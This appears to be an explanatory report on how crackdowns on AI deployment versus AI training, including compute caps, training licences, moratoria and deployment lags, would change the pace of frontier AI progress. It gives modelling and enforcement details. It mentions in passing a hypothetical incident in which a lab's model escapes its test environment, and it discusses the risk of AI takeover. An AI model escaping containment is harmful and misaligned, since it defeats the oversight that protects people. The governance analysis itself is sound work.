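# How crackdowns on AI deployment and on AI training would each change the pace of frontier progress

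## What is the difference between a crackdown on deployment and one on training?

Only a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Governments can restrict these companies at two points. A deployment-targeted rule restricts the release, sale or use of a finished model, for example by requiring identity checks on customers, requiring a licence before release, or banning the use of AI in some sector. A training-targeted rule restricts the building of more capable models, through a cap on computing power, a licence required before training, or a moratorium. Either kind could follow a serious AI incident, and the press would probably call either one a crackdown, but they may have very different effects on how soon stronger systems arrive.

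Whether a government restricts deployment or training is likely to depend on where it puts the blame for an incident. If criminals use a public chatbot to break into a hospital's computers, identity checks or stricter terms of release look like the remedy. If a lab's own model gets out of a test environment and does the same damage, there is no customer to check, and the argument moves to whether the company should have built the model at all. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to control the speed of AI progress sooner or later, perhaps because misuse and loss-of-control incidents keep happening, and warns that policymakers without a worked-out mechanism will choose a flawed one. For example, a government that wants time to prepare for stronger systems could pass a rule that changes who buys this year's models without delaying next year's. It could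 also halt research in response to a fraud problem.

In 2026 much of this debate used the term "pacing". More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support tools for setting the speed of automated AI development. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) defines pacing as intervening to delay when companies develop AI of a given capability.

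### Where each rule acts in the life of a model

"Compute" means computing power, and also the number of operations a job takes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, divides a model's life into development and deployment. To compare rules, it helps to divide it further into experiments, the training run, internal deployment and external deployment.

Researchers first experiment with designs, training methods and mixtures of data, usually at small scale, and keep what works. A research-compute cap limits the share of a lab's compute that may go to making models more capable, which covers both these experiments and the training runs that follow. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping that share at 15%.

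The training run comes next. In pre-training, the model learns general knowledge from a very large dataset, and in post-training the lab refines it with methods such as learning from human feedback. Three policy instruments apply at this stage.

- A training-run cap limits the number of operations that a developer may use to train one model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that opposes the building of superhuman AI, drafted an international agreement in 2025 that would forbid runs above 10^24 operations, far below the size of current frontier runs.
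- A training licence is a permission that a developer needs from the government before a large run begins. The US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed in 2023 that an independent body should license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models.
- A moratorium bans training above some level, for a fixed or open-ended period. The best-known example is the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model.

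A cap on training runs differs from a compute threshold, which triggers duties such as reporting or testing but still lets the developer train the model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 (later revoked by President Trump), the EU's AI Act of 2024 and California's Senate Bill 1047 (vetoed by the governor) all set thresholds of this kind. The article on thresholds recommends using them this way, as a filter for closer scrutiny. It also points out that nobody has agreed on what to count. Most estimates of training compute include only the final pre-training run. The AI Act also counts synthetic data and fine-tuning, and the Californian bill would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new one once the fine-tuning took more than 3×10^25 operations. A cap that counted only pre-training would not limit the compute a lab could use for post-training.

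Internal deployment begins when a lab starts using a new model inside the company, often for AI research. The relevant rule here is a required waiting period between training a model and using it for AI research. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests letting companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, by two members of the group (elifland and romeo, 2026), distinguishes this moving lag from a freeze, which sets a fixed capability level above which no model may do AI research. It also distinguishes rules that cover only internal use from "uniform" rules, which hold the model back from customers for the same time.

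External deployment, making the model available to customers or the public, is the last stage, and the three deployment-targeted rules all act on it.

- A release licence is a permission that a company needs before it offers a model to customers. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, come close: providers of services that can sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.
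- An identity check obliges a provider to establish who its users are. China's rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated media, have required this since January 2023.
- A sector ban forbids the use of AI for some purpose or in some field. The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

All eight rules can be judged by Larsen and Dean's argument that a rule slows development only if it reduces an input (training compute, experiment compute, human labour or automated labour) or makes labs use their inputs less efficiently. Caps, moratoria and refused training licences do this by design, and a waiting period reduces automated labour by making labs do research with older models. An identity check doesn't reduce any input. Neither does a refused release licence, since the lab still has the model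 and can use it for research. A rule that targets deployment can therefore affect the frontier only indirectly, through the money that customers pay or the data that their use generates.

### Where a lab's compute goes

How much each rule could affect a lab depends on how the lab divides its chips. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish audited figures on this, and they give an example disclosure, with hypothetical numbers, from before and after a shift of compute away from capabilities research.

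| Use of compute | What it includes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | Experiments, data generation, training, and AI agents that work on these | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | Chat products, coding tools and access for developers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | Conversations that the lab later trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Programs that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
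| Other research | Research that adds little to capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | Spare machines, downtime, new equipment not yet running | 7% | 7% |

The small third row matters for enforcement. The AI Futures Project notes that a lab could use its customers to advance its research, for instance by training on their logs or by having an outside company generate data and send it back. Under a compute rule, it would therefore forbid labs from training on customer data or buying AI-generated data.

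The example is consistent with the law-journal article's point that a popular model can use several orders of magnitude more compute answering its users than it used in training. The article compares those answers with a single final pre-training run, while the budget covers everything the lab does, including experiments that lead to no product and the training of future models.

Few real figures are available on how labs divide their compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. Most of it went to research and development, and the final training runs of released models took only a minority of that research compute. If other labs are similar, a cap on training runs would apply directly to a fairly small part of a lab's compute budget, while a cap on research compute would apply to most of it. Epoch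 AI's more recent figures are totals that don't separate research from serving customers. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* covers the compute available to each leading developer, and Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* discloses some of the company's internal figures. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, and research driven by AI about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The safety figure is consistent with the illustrative budget, where other research makes up 4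 of the 68 points for all research, or about 6%. The categories do not match exactly, and one week at one company is thin evidence, but the example is at least plausible on this point.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides a committed stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If a regulator wants more safety research, taking chips from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive, while taking them from capability research delays those capabilities. By the same reasoning, a rule that only shrinks the customers' share does not slow the lab's progress, and may free chips for research. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the lab has its chips whatever its customers pay, but real labs buy next year's chips partly with this year's revenue.

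### Measuring progress

Progress is usually measured in effective compute, which is the compute a lab uses for training multiplied by its gain in efficiency. If better algorithms or data let the lab reach the same test score with a tenth of the operations, its efficiency has grown tenfold. Software progress is the growth of this efficiency gain over time.

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. The law-journal article cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, or multiplying it by roughly 2.5 each year. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter collects estimates for pre-training that range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 a year. With post-training included, the essay's best guess is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The data behind these estimates are poor because labs rarely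 disclose training compute and tests stop being informative once models master them. The essay also compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used about as much training compute but did much worse on a standard test of knowledge. The comparison implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

Given these numbers, a cap on the size of training runs would slow progress but not stop it by itself. If a government froze the size of the largest run and software progress continued at 10 times a year, effective compute would still grow tenfold in the first year. Without the freeze, it would grow 40 to 50 times, assuming training compute kept growing at the 4 to 5 times a year that the article reports for 2010 to 2024.

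It is uncertain whether software progress would continue under a cap on run size, because that depends on where the gains come from. The Epoch AI essay gives two explanations for the size of the gains. One is better data, which a lab can keep improving under a cap, and the other is that some innovations help more at larger scale. In one experiment it describes, the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in small runs, and 26 times less in runs thirty times as large. If most software progress is of this kind, a cap would slow software progress too. But the experiment stopped at about 10^18 operations, and frontier runs are millions of times bigger, so the essay treats the result as suggestive.

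Policymakers care more about when a particular capability arrives than about effective compute. A milestone delay is how much later a named capability level arrives than it would have without the rule. The two most useful milestones here are a superhuman AI researcher and top-expert-dominating AI. The first fully automates AI research, so progress no longer depends on human scientists. The second outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could automate nearly all white-collar work. The AI Futures Project defines top-expert-dominating AI and an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, which is the point where companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. In a worked example, it assumes that going from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI takes a year and a half at full speed.

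The same rule can delay one milestone much more than another. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, labs progress faster under a waiting period than under compute minimums at lower capability levels, but more slowly at higher ones. An estimate of a rule's delay therefore means little unless it specifies the milestone.

### A formula for software progress

To get from a change in a lab's resources to a change in its speed, forecasters need some assumption about how researchers and chips combine. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a simple one in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

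rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here means research work, including any speedup from AI, and Greenblatt measures it by how many times faster the staff effectively work. Research compute means the compute that runs experiments. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed of progress. Doubling labour alone raises the speed by about 46%. Halving research compute alone reduces the speed to about 73% of its original level, and cutting compute to a tenth reduces it to about 35%.

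The exponents are assumptions based on Greenblatt's judgement. Greenblatt also finds 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, as well as the reverse. With a tenth of its research compute, a lab would keep half its speed if the compute exponent were 0.3 and a fifth if it were 0.7. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold in either input. The formula also covers only software progress. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, so staff working four times faster would speed up software progress by about 2.15 times and AI progress as a whole by about 1.75 times.

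Economists call this form a Cobb-Douglas function. It lets a lab make up for lost chips with extra labour, at a steadily worsening rate. The main alternative, a CES function, can describe a world in which that substitution soon fails, because extra researchers have nothing to run their ideas on. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) writes the relationship in a general form that allows for either:

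dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is research compute and L is labour. F can be any rule for combining K and L, including Greenblatt's. θ sets the overall productivity of research, and λ, which is at most 1, lets extra effort yield less than proportional results. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. Greenblatt deliberately leaves out this effect and describes speed at a single moment. Over a long restriction, the effect would somewhat reduce the loss, because a slowed lab still has the easier discoveries ahead of it.

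Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume instead that software progress comes from investment in compute, with no separate role for automated labour. They study time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR of how long a task AI agents can complete. Time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this and their model they derive that the two growth rates must be proportional. If they are right, a slowdown in compute growth would slow the growth of time horizon proportionally, and automated researchers could not make up for it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker describe their experimental support as limited.

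Even within Greenblatt's formula, a research-compute cap can reduce both terms, because AI agents do a growing part of the labour and run on the same chips. How much they contribute is in dispute. According to Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli applies Greenblatt's formula and objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute. Counting that extra compute brings AI's share below half, which Tadepalli takes as an argument for restricting research compute. Outsiders cannot easily check who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators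 had found most informative.

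## How much would a cap on compute slow progress?

A government could cap compute in three ways. Besides the training-run cap and the research-compute cap described above, it could impose a total-compute cap, which limits the number of chips a lab may run for any purpose. In the example budget, capabilities research takes 64 of every 100 chips, and each cap would change that budget differently.

Under a training-run cap, the lab keeps all 100 chips and may still use 64 of them for research. It gives up only its largest runs, and it can move the chips from those runs to experiments, data generation or further training of its existing models. Further training can improve a model a lot. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, an OpenAI model with additional reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. With a small amount of extra compute, the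 score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Reasoning training needs a strong pre-trained model to start from, so a very low cap would limit these gains too.

A 15% cap on research compute would cut research from 64 of the lab's 100 chips to 15, which experiments, AI research agents and training runs would all have to share. The lab couldn't make up the loss by taking chips from its customers, but it could buy more chips, because the cap is a share of its total compute and allows more research as that total grows.

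A cap on total compute lets the lab decide how to split its chips between research and customers. If a government cut the lab from 100 chips to 75, the lab could in principle keep all 64 research chips and serve customers with the other 11, though it would lose much of its revenue. A mild cap could therefore fall mostly on customers, while a severe one would have to shrink research as well. A cap that covered only the leading labs would also miss a lot of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced American developers together probably used less than half.

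The cap on total compute is the easiest to check, because inspectors mainly need to count hardware. An advisory board to the United Nations (2025) says they can do this by examining operations per second, memory and the connections between devices. A cap on research compute also requires them to know what the chips are being used for.

### When compute grows more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives the proportional relation above between the growth of compute and the growth of time horizon, starting from two observations about 2019 to 2025. Time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's compute for research and development (experiments and training, but not serving customers) grew at a roughly constant exponential rate.

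They then assume that time horizon depends on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier from better algorithms. F can be any smooth function. They also assume that algorithms improve with experiment compute, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

This is the general formula for software progress given above, with compute as the only input and φ written as 1 − β. The higher β is, the faster new ideas get harder to find.

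Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows at a steady rate, A can grow at a steady rate only when A^β grows as fast as E^λ. The growth rate of A therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. With compute growing as fast as it does now, settling takes months, so Whitfill and colleagues ignore the transition.

The growth rate of time horizon is then γ × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E), where γ is the percentage by which time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. If a lab always splits its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportion, C and E both grow at the rate of the total, g. So:

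growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Both growth rates were constant from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and use an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Together, these imply that 10% more research compute eventually lengthens time horizon by about 9%.

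To test whether γ is constant, they used two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family share the same algorithms but differ in size and training compute. They inferred Qwen's time horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than is standard. If γ is constant, time horizon plotted against compute on logarithmic scales is a straight line, with the same slope for both families. A single shared slope gave an R² of 0.906 over 30 data points, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The line flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same amount of data, which is inefficient for the largest. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949.

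Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive, since it comes from only two model families and some flattening remained. The test also covers only γ, so it provides no evidence on whether experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress, the assumption that matters most for a research-compute cap.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, in which compute keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. In it, AI agents complete tasks that take a person one month with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, they reach these tasks seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer at 80% because agents take longer to reach a given task length at that reliability, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. The delays are longer still in a variant where γ declines as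 compute grows, with one-week tasks at 50% reliability coming seven years late instead of two.

These delays come from a company running short of money for chips, but the same relation would apply to a government cap. If a government stopped a lab's research compute from growing, time horizon would eventually stop growing exponentially too. If it instead cut the lab's research compute tenfold once, and the compute then kept growing fourfold a year, time horizon would return to its old growth rate. The lasting delay would be the time the lab needed to regrow its compute tenfold, about 1.7 years.

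The model rules out by assumption a software-only explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without additional chips. Such an explosion can happen only if labour, human or automated, can speed up research by itself, and Whitfill and colleagues leave labour out. In an appendix they add human researchers, using an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows by a factor of 1.6 a year. Halving compute growth then reduces the growth of time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model. But the appendix considers only a workforce that grows at a modest, steady rate, while people who expect an explosion have in mind millions of AI researchers arriving within a year or two.

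### Ten times less research compute

A 2026 estimate allows for rapid software progress during takeoff, the period in which AI automates AI research and then far surpasses human ability. It uses the AI Futures Model, the simulation behind the AI Futures Project's projections. In the model, takeoff is about 6 times slower with a tenth of the research compute (80% interval 3.5 to 8). Research compute covers experiments, AI research agents and final training runs, and the lab cuts all three in the same proportion.

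The estimate compares two labs that have just reached the same capability. One freezes its compute and labour at their current level. The other cuts its compute to a tenth and freezes it there. N is how many times longer the second lab takes to reach the next milestone.

The estimate treats capability as something that builds up over time, counting each operation at the lab's software efficiency when it was run. A common alternative is to multiply all the compute a lab has ever used for training by its current software efficiency, but this works badly for a sudden cut in compute. Dividing the accumulated compute by ten would mean that the lab had lost most of its past training. Leaving it unchanged would mean that each new algorithm improved training runs that ended years ago, without using any more compute.

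In the derivation, M is the capability of the best model, T is the number of training operations the lab performs per year, and S is the lab's software efficiency.

1. Capability grows by T × S per year, so its proportional growth rate is T × S / M. When the lab cuts T tenfold, this rate immediately falls tenfold.
2. The rate then partly recovers. Software keeps improving while M grows slowly, so T × S / M rises until capability grows as fast as software does.
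3. Software grows at the rate R / S^β, where R is research effort and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.
4. Now compare the two labs at the same capability M. The restricted lab has k times fewer training operations and moves N times more slowly. By step 1, its software must be k/N times better than the other lab's. It has had longer to improve its software, and it needs better software to reach the same capability with fewer operations.
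5. The restricted lab's research effort is also f times smaller, and its ideas are harder to find because its software is further along. By step 3, it is therefore slower by a factor of N = f × (k/N)^β.
6. Solving for N gives N = (f × k^β)^(1/(1+β)).

The formula gives sensible results at its extremes. If ideas don't get harder to find (β = 0), the slowdown equals the fall in research effort, f. If they get harder to find extremely fast, software can't compensate for lost training compute, and the slowdown approaches the full factor k.

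For a tenfold cut, k is 10. With the compute exponent of 0.45 from Greenblatt's formula, research effort falls by a factor of 10^0.45, or about 2.8. If β is 1, N is the square root of 2.8 × 10, which is about 5.3.

The result isn't very sensitive to β. With the same f, N is about 4.3 if β is 0.5 and 6.5 if β is 2. The fall in research effort, f, matters more. The value of 2.8 assumes that the lab loses experiments but no researchers, yet during takeoff the AI agents doing the research would run on the same chips. If AI did all the labour, and cutting the number of agents tenfold slowed their work only about threefold because large teams duplicate effort, f would be about 5.3 and N about 7.3. The published median of 6 lies between these two cases.

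In the simulations, N ranged only from 5.2 to about 6 depending on the capability level at which the cut happened. For a cut two years before the Automated Coder milestone, the median was about 5. Most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about how fast software is improving today. The next largest source is uncertainty about how much experiment compute affects software progress, which in the AI Futures Model is based on a poll of AI researchers. The estimate also assumes that AI development is a single continuous training run. Labs sometimes start from scratch, which takes much longer on a tenth of the chips, so the true slowdown is probably somewhat larger.

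The figure of 6 applies only to the time between the cut and the milestone, not to the total time from today. It compares the restricted lab with one whose compute has stopped growing. If the other lab's compute kept growing, the restricted lab would fall further behind.

### How much compute does an innovation need?

The history of individual inventions suggests that compute matters less. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and works out how much compute the original researchers used. Researchers could have found about half of the 36 under a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. They could also have found about half with only eight H100s, Nvidia's widely used AI chip. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely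 to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, which one might not expect from a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Some of the 36 innovations took very little compute. The researchers who invented the Transformer ran all their experiments on one machine with eight older chips. Nine of the innovations needed almost no operations, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and need no training run to prove that they work. Some of these still need many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading a large model over many processors, took negligible operations but about 50 H100s' worth of hardware, so a cap on operations would have allowed it but a hardware cap of eight chips would not.

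Among algorithmic innovations that used more than negligible compute, the number of operations grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the amount of hardware by about 2.1. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need around 1,000 H100s, and the median among those with non-negligible compute will need 10^24 operations. Barnett says caps at those levels could slow algorithmic progress, though they would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

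Barnett's catalogue and the tenfold estimate give different answers mainly because they concern different restrictions. The catalogue measures whether each successful project would fit under a limit on its size, not how many projects a lab can run. Suppose a lab has 8,000 chips for experiments and each project takes eight. A limit of eight chips per project would leave all 1,000 projects running, but a tenfold cut in the lab's experiment compute would leave 100. If one idea in fifty works, the lab would get two successes instead of twenty. The real loss would be smaller, because the lab would abandon its least promising ideas first and run smaller tests. But failed experiments use a large share of research compute, and published papers leave most of them out. Barnett acknowledges this, and also that confirming an innovation at full scale often takes much more compute than discovering it.

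However, Barnett notes that the researchers had no particular reason to economise on compute. Under a cap, they would stop failing experiments earlier and look for ideas that take less compute to test. So some of the innovations that used more compute than the cap allows would probably have been possible within it.

The catalogue also counts every innovation equally, though some are worth far more than others. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) sorts algorithmic advances by whether they help small models or only large ones. Josephson's team tested several of them on a reduced version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Combining three that work at any scale let the model reach the same quality with about 3.5 times less compute. Advances that need scale, above all the Transformer and its derivatives, can reduce the compute needed by 10 to 50 times or more,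 and Josephson estimates that they account for perhaps 99% of the total gain to date. The tests used a small model, and the classification relies partly on a reading of the literature.

DeepSeek-V3 is evidence for both sides of the argument. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, while the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on more powerful H100s. Export controls limited which chips DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, could get, and clever algorithms made up for much of the difference. But Josephson points out that the most important of those algorithms work best at large scale.

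If most gains depend on scale, a training-run cap would slow software progress more than Barnett's count suggests. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites a projection of how much algorithms improved between 2017 and 2025. In that projection, algorithms became about 21,400 times more efficient with the actual growth in training compute, but would have become only about 155 times more efficient if compute had been held at 10^18 operations per run. Efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of the smaller gain comes from the Transformer.

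On these numbers, freezing the size of training runs would roughly halve the speed of algorithmic progress in pre-training, and Forethought infers that a hard cap would slow progress more than earlier estimates implied. This is uncertain, partly because nobody has measured how much reasoning training and other post-training methods depend on scale, though Forethought thinks it rather likely that they do. Also, if each scale of compute makes different discoveries possible, past progress is a weak guide to how many remain at the current scale.

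### Can extra researchers replace lost chips?

The dispute behind these estimates began over a different question, whether AI systems could cause an explosion in software progress without more chips. The objection is that extra researchers would soon have no chips to test their ideas on, a situation the CES function above can describe.

The function is:

speed of software progress = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

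K is research compute, L is research labour, and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ determines how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 0 the function is Cobb-Douglas, and extra labour can raise speed without limit. If ρ is negative and compute stays at today's level, the term with L vanishes as labour grows without limit, so speed can't exceed α^(1/ρ) times today's. Epoch AI has drawn on a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4. With α at one half, the ceiling is then about 6 times today's speed, too low for an explosion to last long.

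Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) disputes these figures. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, because firms reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful, and fast AI researchers might do this in days or weeks. The estimates also cover only the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. In a survey Forethought cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be 6 times faster if every researcher were as good as the best.

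Forethought also argues that experiments are the scarce input and that their number isn't fixed, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter. But the number of those that the world could run fell sharply over the past decade, because training runs grew much faster than the supply of AI chips, and algorithmic progress still didn't slow. Josephson answers that what labs now call a small experiment may use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Experiments of that size may be large enough to show which ideas will work at scale, which would explain why progress continued, but only labs with plenty of compute can run many of them.

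Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. It estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a software explosion, which it defines as effective compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

The same formula can estimate how much a lab would slow down if a cap reduced its compute. The table shows the slowdown in software progress from a tenfold cut in research compute, with α set to one half.

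| ρ | Highest possible speed with unlimited labour and today's compute | Slowdown from a tenfold cut, with today's labour | Slowdown from a tenfold cut, with 1,000 times today's labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | No limit | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times today's | 3.6 times | 6.8 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times today's | 4.1 times | 9.1 times |
| −1 | 2 times today's | 5.5 times | 10 times |

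With today's labour, the dispute hardly matters, because a tenfold cut in compute slows software progress by a factor of 3 to 6 in every row of the table. It matters much more once AI supplies far more labour than people do. A cap then slows progress almost in proportion to the cut if compute is a hard bottleneck, but only by a factor of about 3 if it isn't. So people who think a compute bottleneck would prevent a software explosion should also expect a cap on research compute to be especially effective late in takeoff. The table holds labour constant, so the slowdown would be larger if the cap also removed the chips that run AI researchers.

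The newest evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic between August and October 2026, which Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. This seems to count against the proportional relation between compute and time horizon, which implies that doubling the pace requires compute to grow twice as fast.

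There may be no real conflict, because Whitfill and colleagues count experiment compute as well as training compute, and Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to expand its experiments. The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. According to Lorica, estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and the figure falls to 1.4 times when models from other labs are included. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, there is little acceleration to explain.

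### Capping research at 15% of compute

Larsen and Dean have made the most specific proposal so far. From January 2027, it would let a company use at most 15% of its compute for capabilities research, with the rest going to customers, safety work or other purposes. They roughly estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, by a year. They expect a year to be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. They published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

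Greenblatt's formula gives a rough check on the size of the effect. In the example budget, research falls from 64% of compute to 15%. With the compute exponent of 0.45 and no change in labour, software progress would slow to (15/64)^0.45, or about 52% of its former speed. The result would be 65% with an exponent of 0.3 and 36% with an exponent of 0.7. The 64% starting figure is hypothetical, and a lab that already devoted a smaller share of its compute to research would lose less.

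At half speed, a year's worth of software progress takes two years, so a cap that began about a year before the explosion should delay it by about one year. If the explosion were further away, the growth of the lab's total compute would limit the delay. A lab that quadruples its chips every year would, after a little more than a year, have as much compute in its 15% share as it once had in its 64% share. The relation that Whitfill and colleagues derived gives a similar figure, because the lasting delay from a single cut is the time that research compute takes to regrow. Neither calculation allows for AI agents doing more and more of the research.

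A cap that began during takeoff could delay a lab more. For the same cut, the takeoff formula gives a slowdown of about 2.9 times with k at 4.3, f at 1.9 and β at 1, if the lab's total compute stays constant.

Tightening the cap has diminishing effects on software progress. The AI Futures Project has proposed a similar rule that sets minimum shares for other uses, with at least 70% of compute for customers and at least 25% for safety research that the company must publish. That leaves at most 5% for capabilities. The group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. At an effective share of 10%, Greenblatt's formula gives 43% of the former speed, compared with 52% under the 15% cap.

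The AI Futures Project's main criticism of any constant share, including its own, is that most of the extra time comes at relatively low capability levels, when progress would have been slower anyway. The group would prefer most of the delay to come late, when the risks are greater and more capable AI could help with safety research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by felipecalerof, proposes limits on research compute that change as AI advances, and a deployment tax that depends on capability. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, would move compute out of automated AI research only after that research passed a threshold for severe risk. elifland and romeo like the immediate effect of a compute cap and would ideally combine it with a waiting period.

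All of these rules depend on knowing how a lab uses its chips. Lifland argues that even rules that don't mention compute need this information, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored machines. Lifland also prefers slowing software research to only delaying training runs, because delaying runs alone builds up an overhang.

The enforcement method that Larsen and Dean propose, verified compute allocation disclosure, works in four steps.

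1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip, the hours, and the model and data involved. It also records whether the output of a customer's job will go into training.
2. The company converts the hours on different chips to a common unit, then uses a mixture of AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. Any work that improves capabilities counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety.
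3. The company publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes a sample of about 30 projects that it classified as something other than capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute.
4. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

A government could then compare the published share with the 15% limit. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies first publish the figures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires of large AI developers. They want the figures moved as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation, where a false report would carry real legal liability. Anthropic has already published a snapshot of its compute allocation, and it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors.

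Companies under a binding cap would have a strong incentive to misreport, and Larsen and Dean don't think the basic version of their method could withstand deliberate misreporting. They believe additional auditing could keep the error at about 6% even under heavy pressure. If that means six percentage points of a lab's total compute, a company reporting 15% might really be spending 21% on capabilities research. By Greenblatt's formula, its software progress would then run at about 61% of the original speed, compared with 52% for a company that kept to the limit.

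## How much delay would training licences or a moratorium bring?

A cap on compute makes a lab do less research all the time, whereas a licence or moratorium stops part of its work completely for a while. The delay can be as long as the stoppage but is often much shorter, because the lab's other work continues and the lab may catch up afterwards.

### From review time to delay

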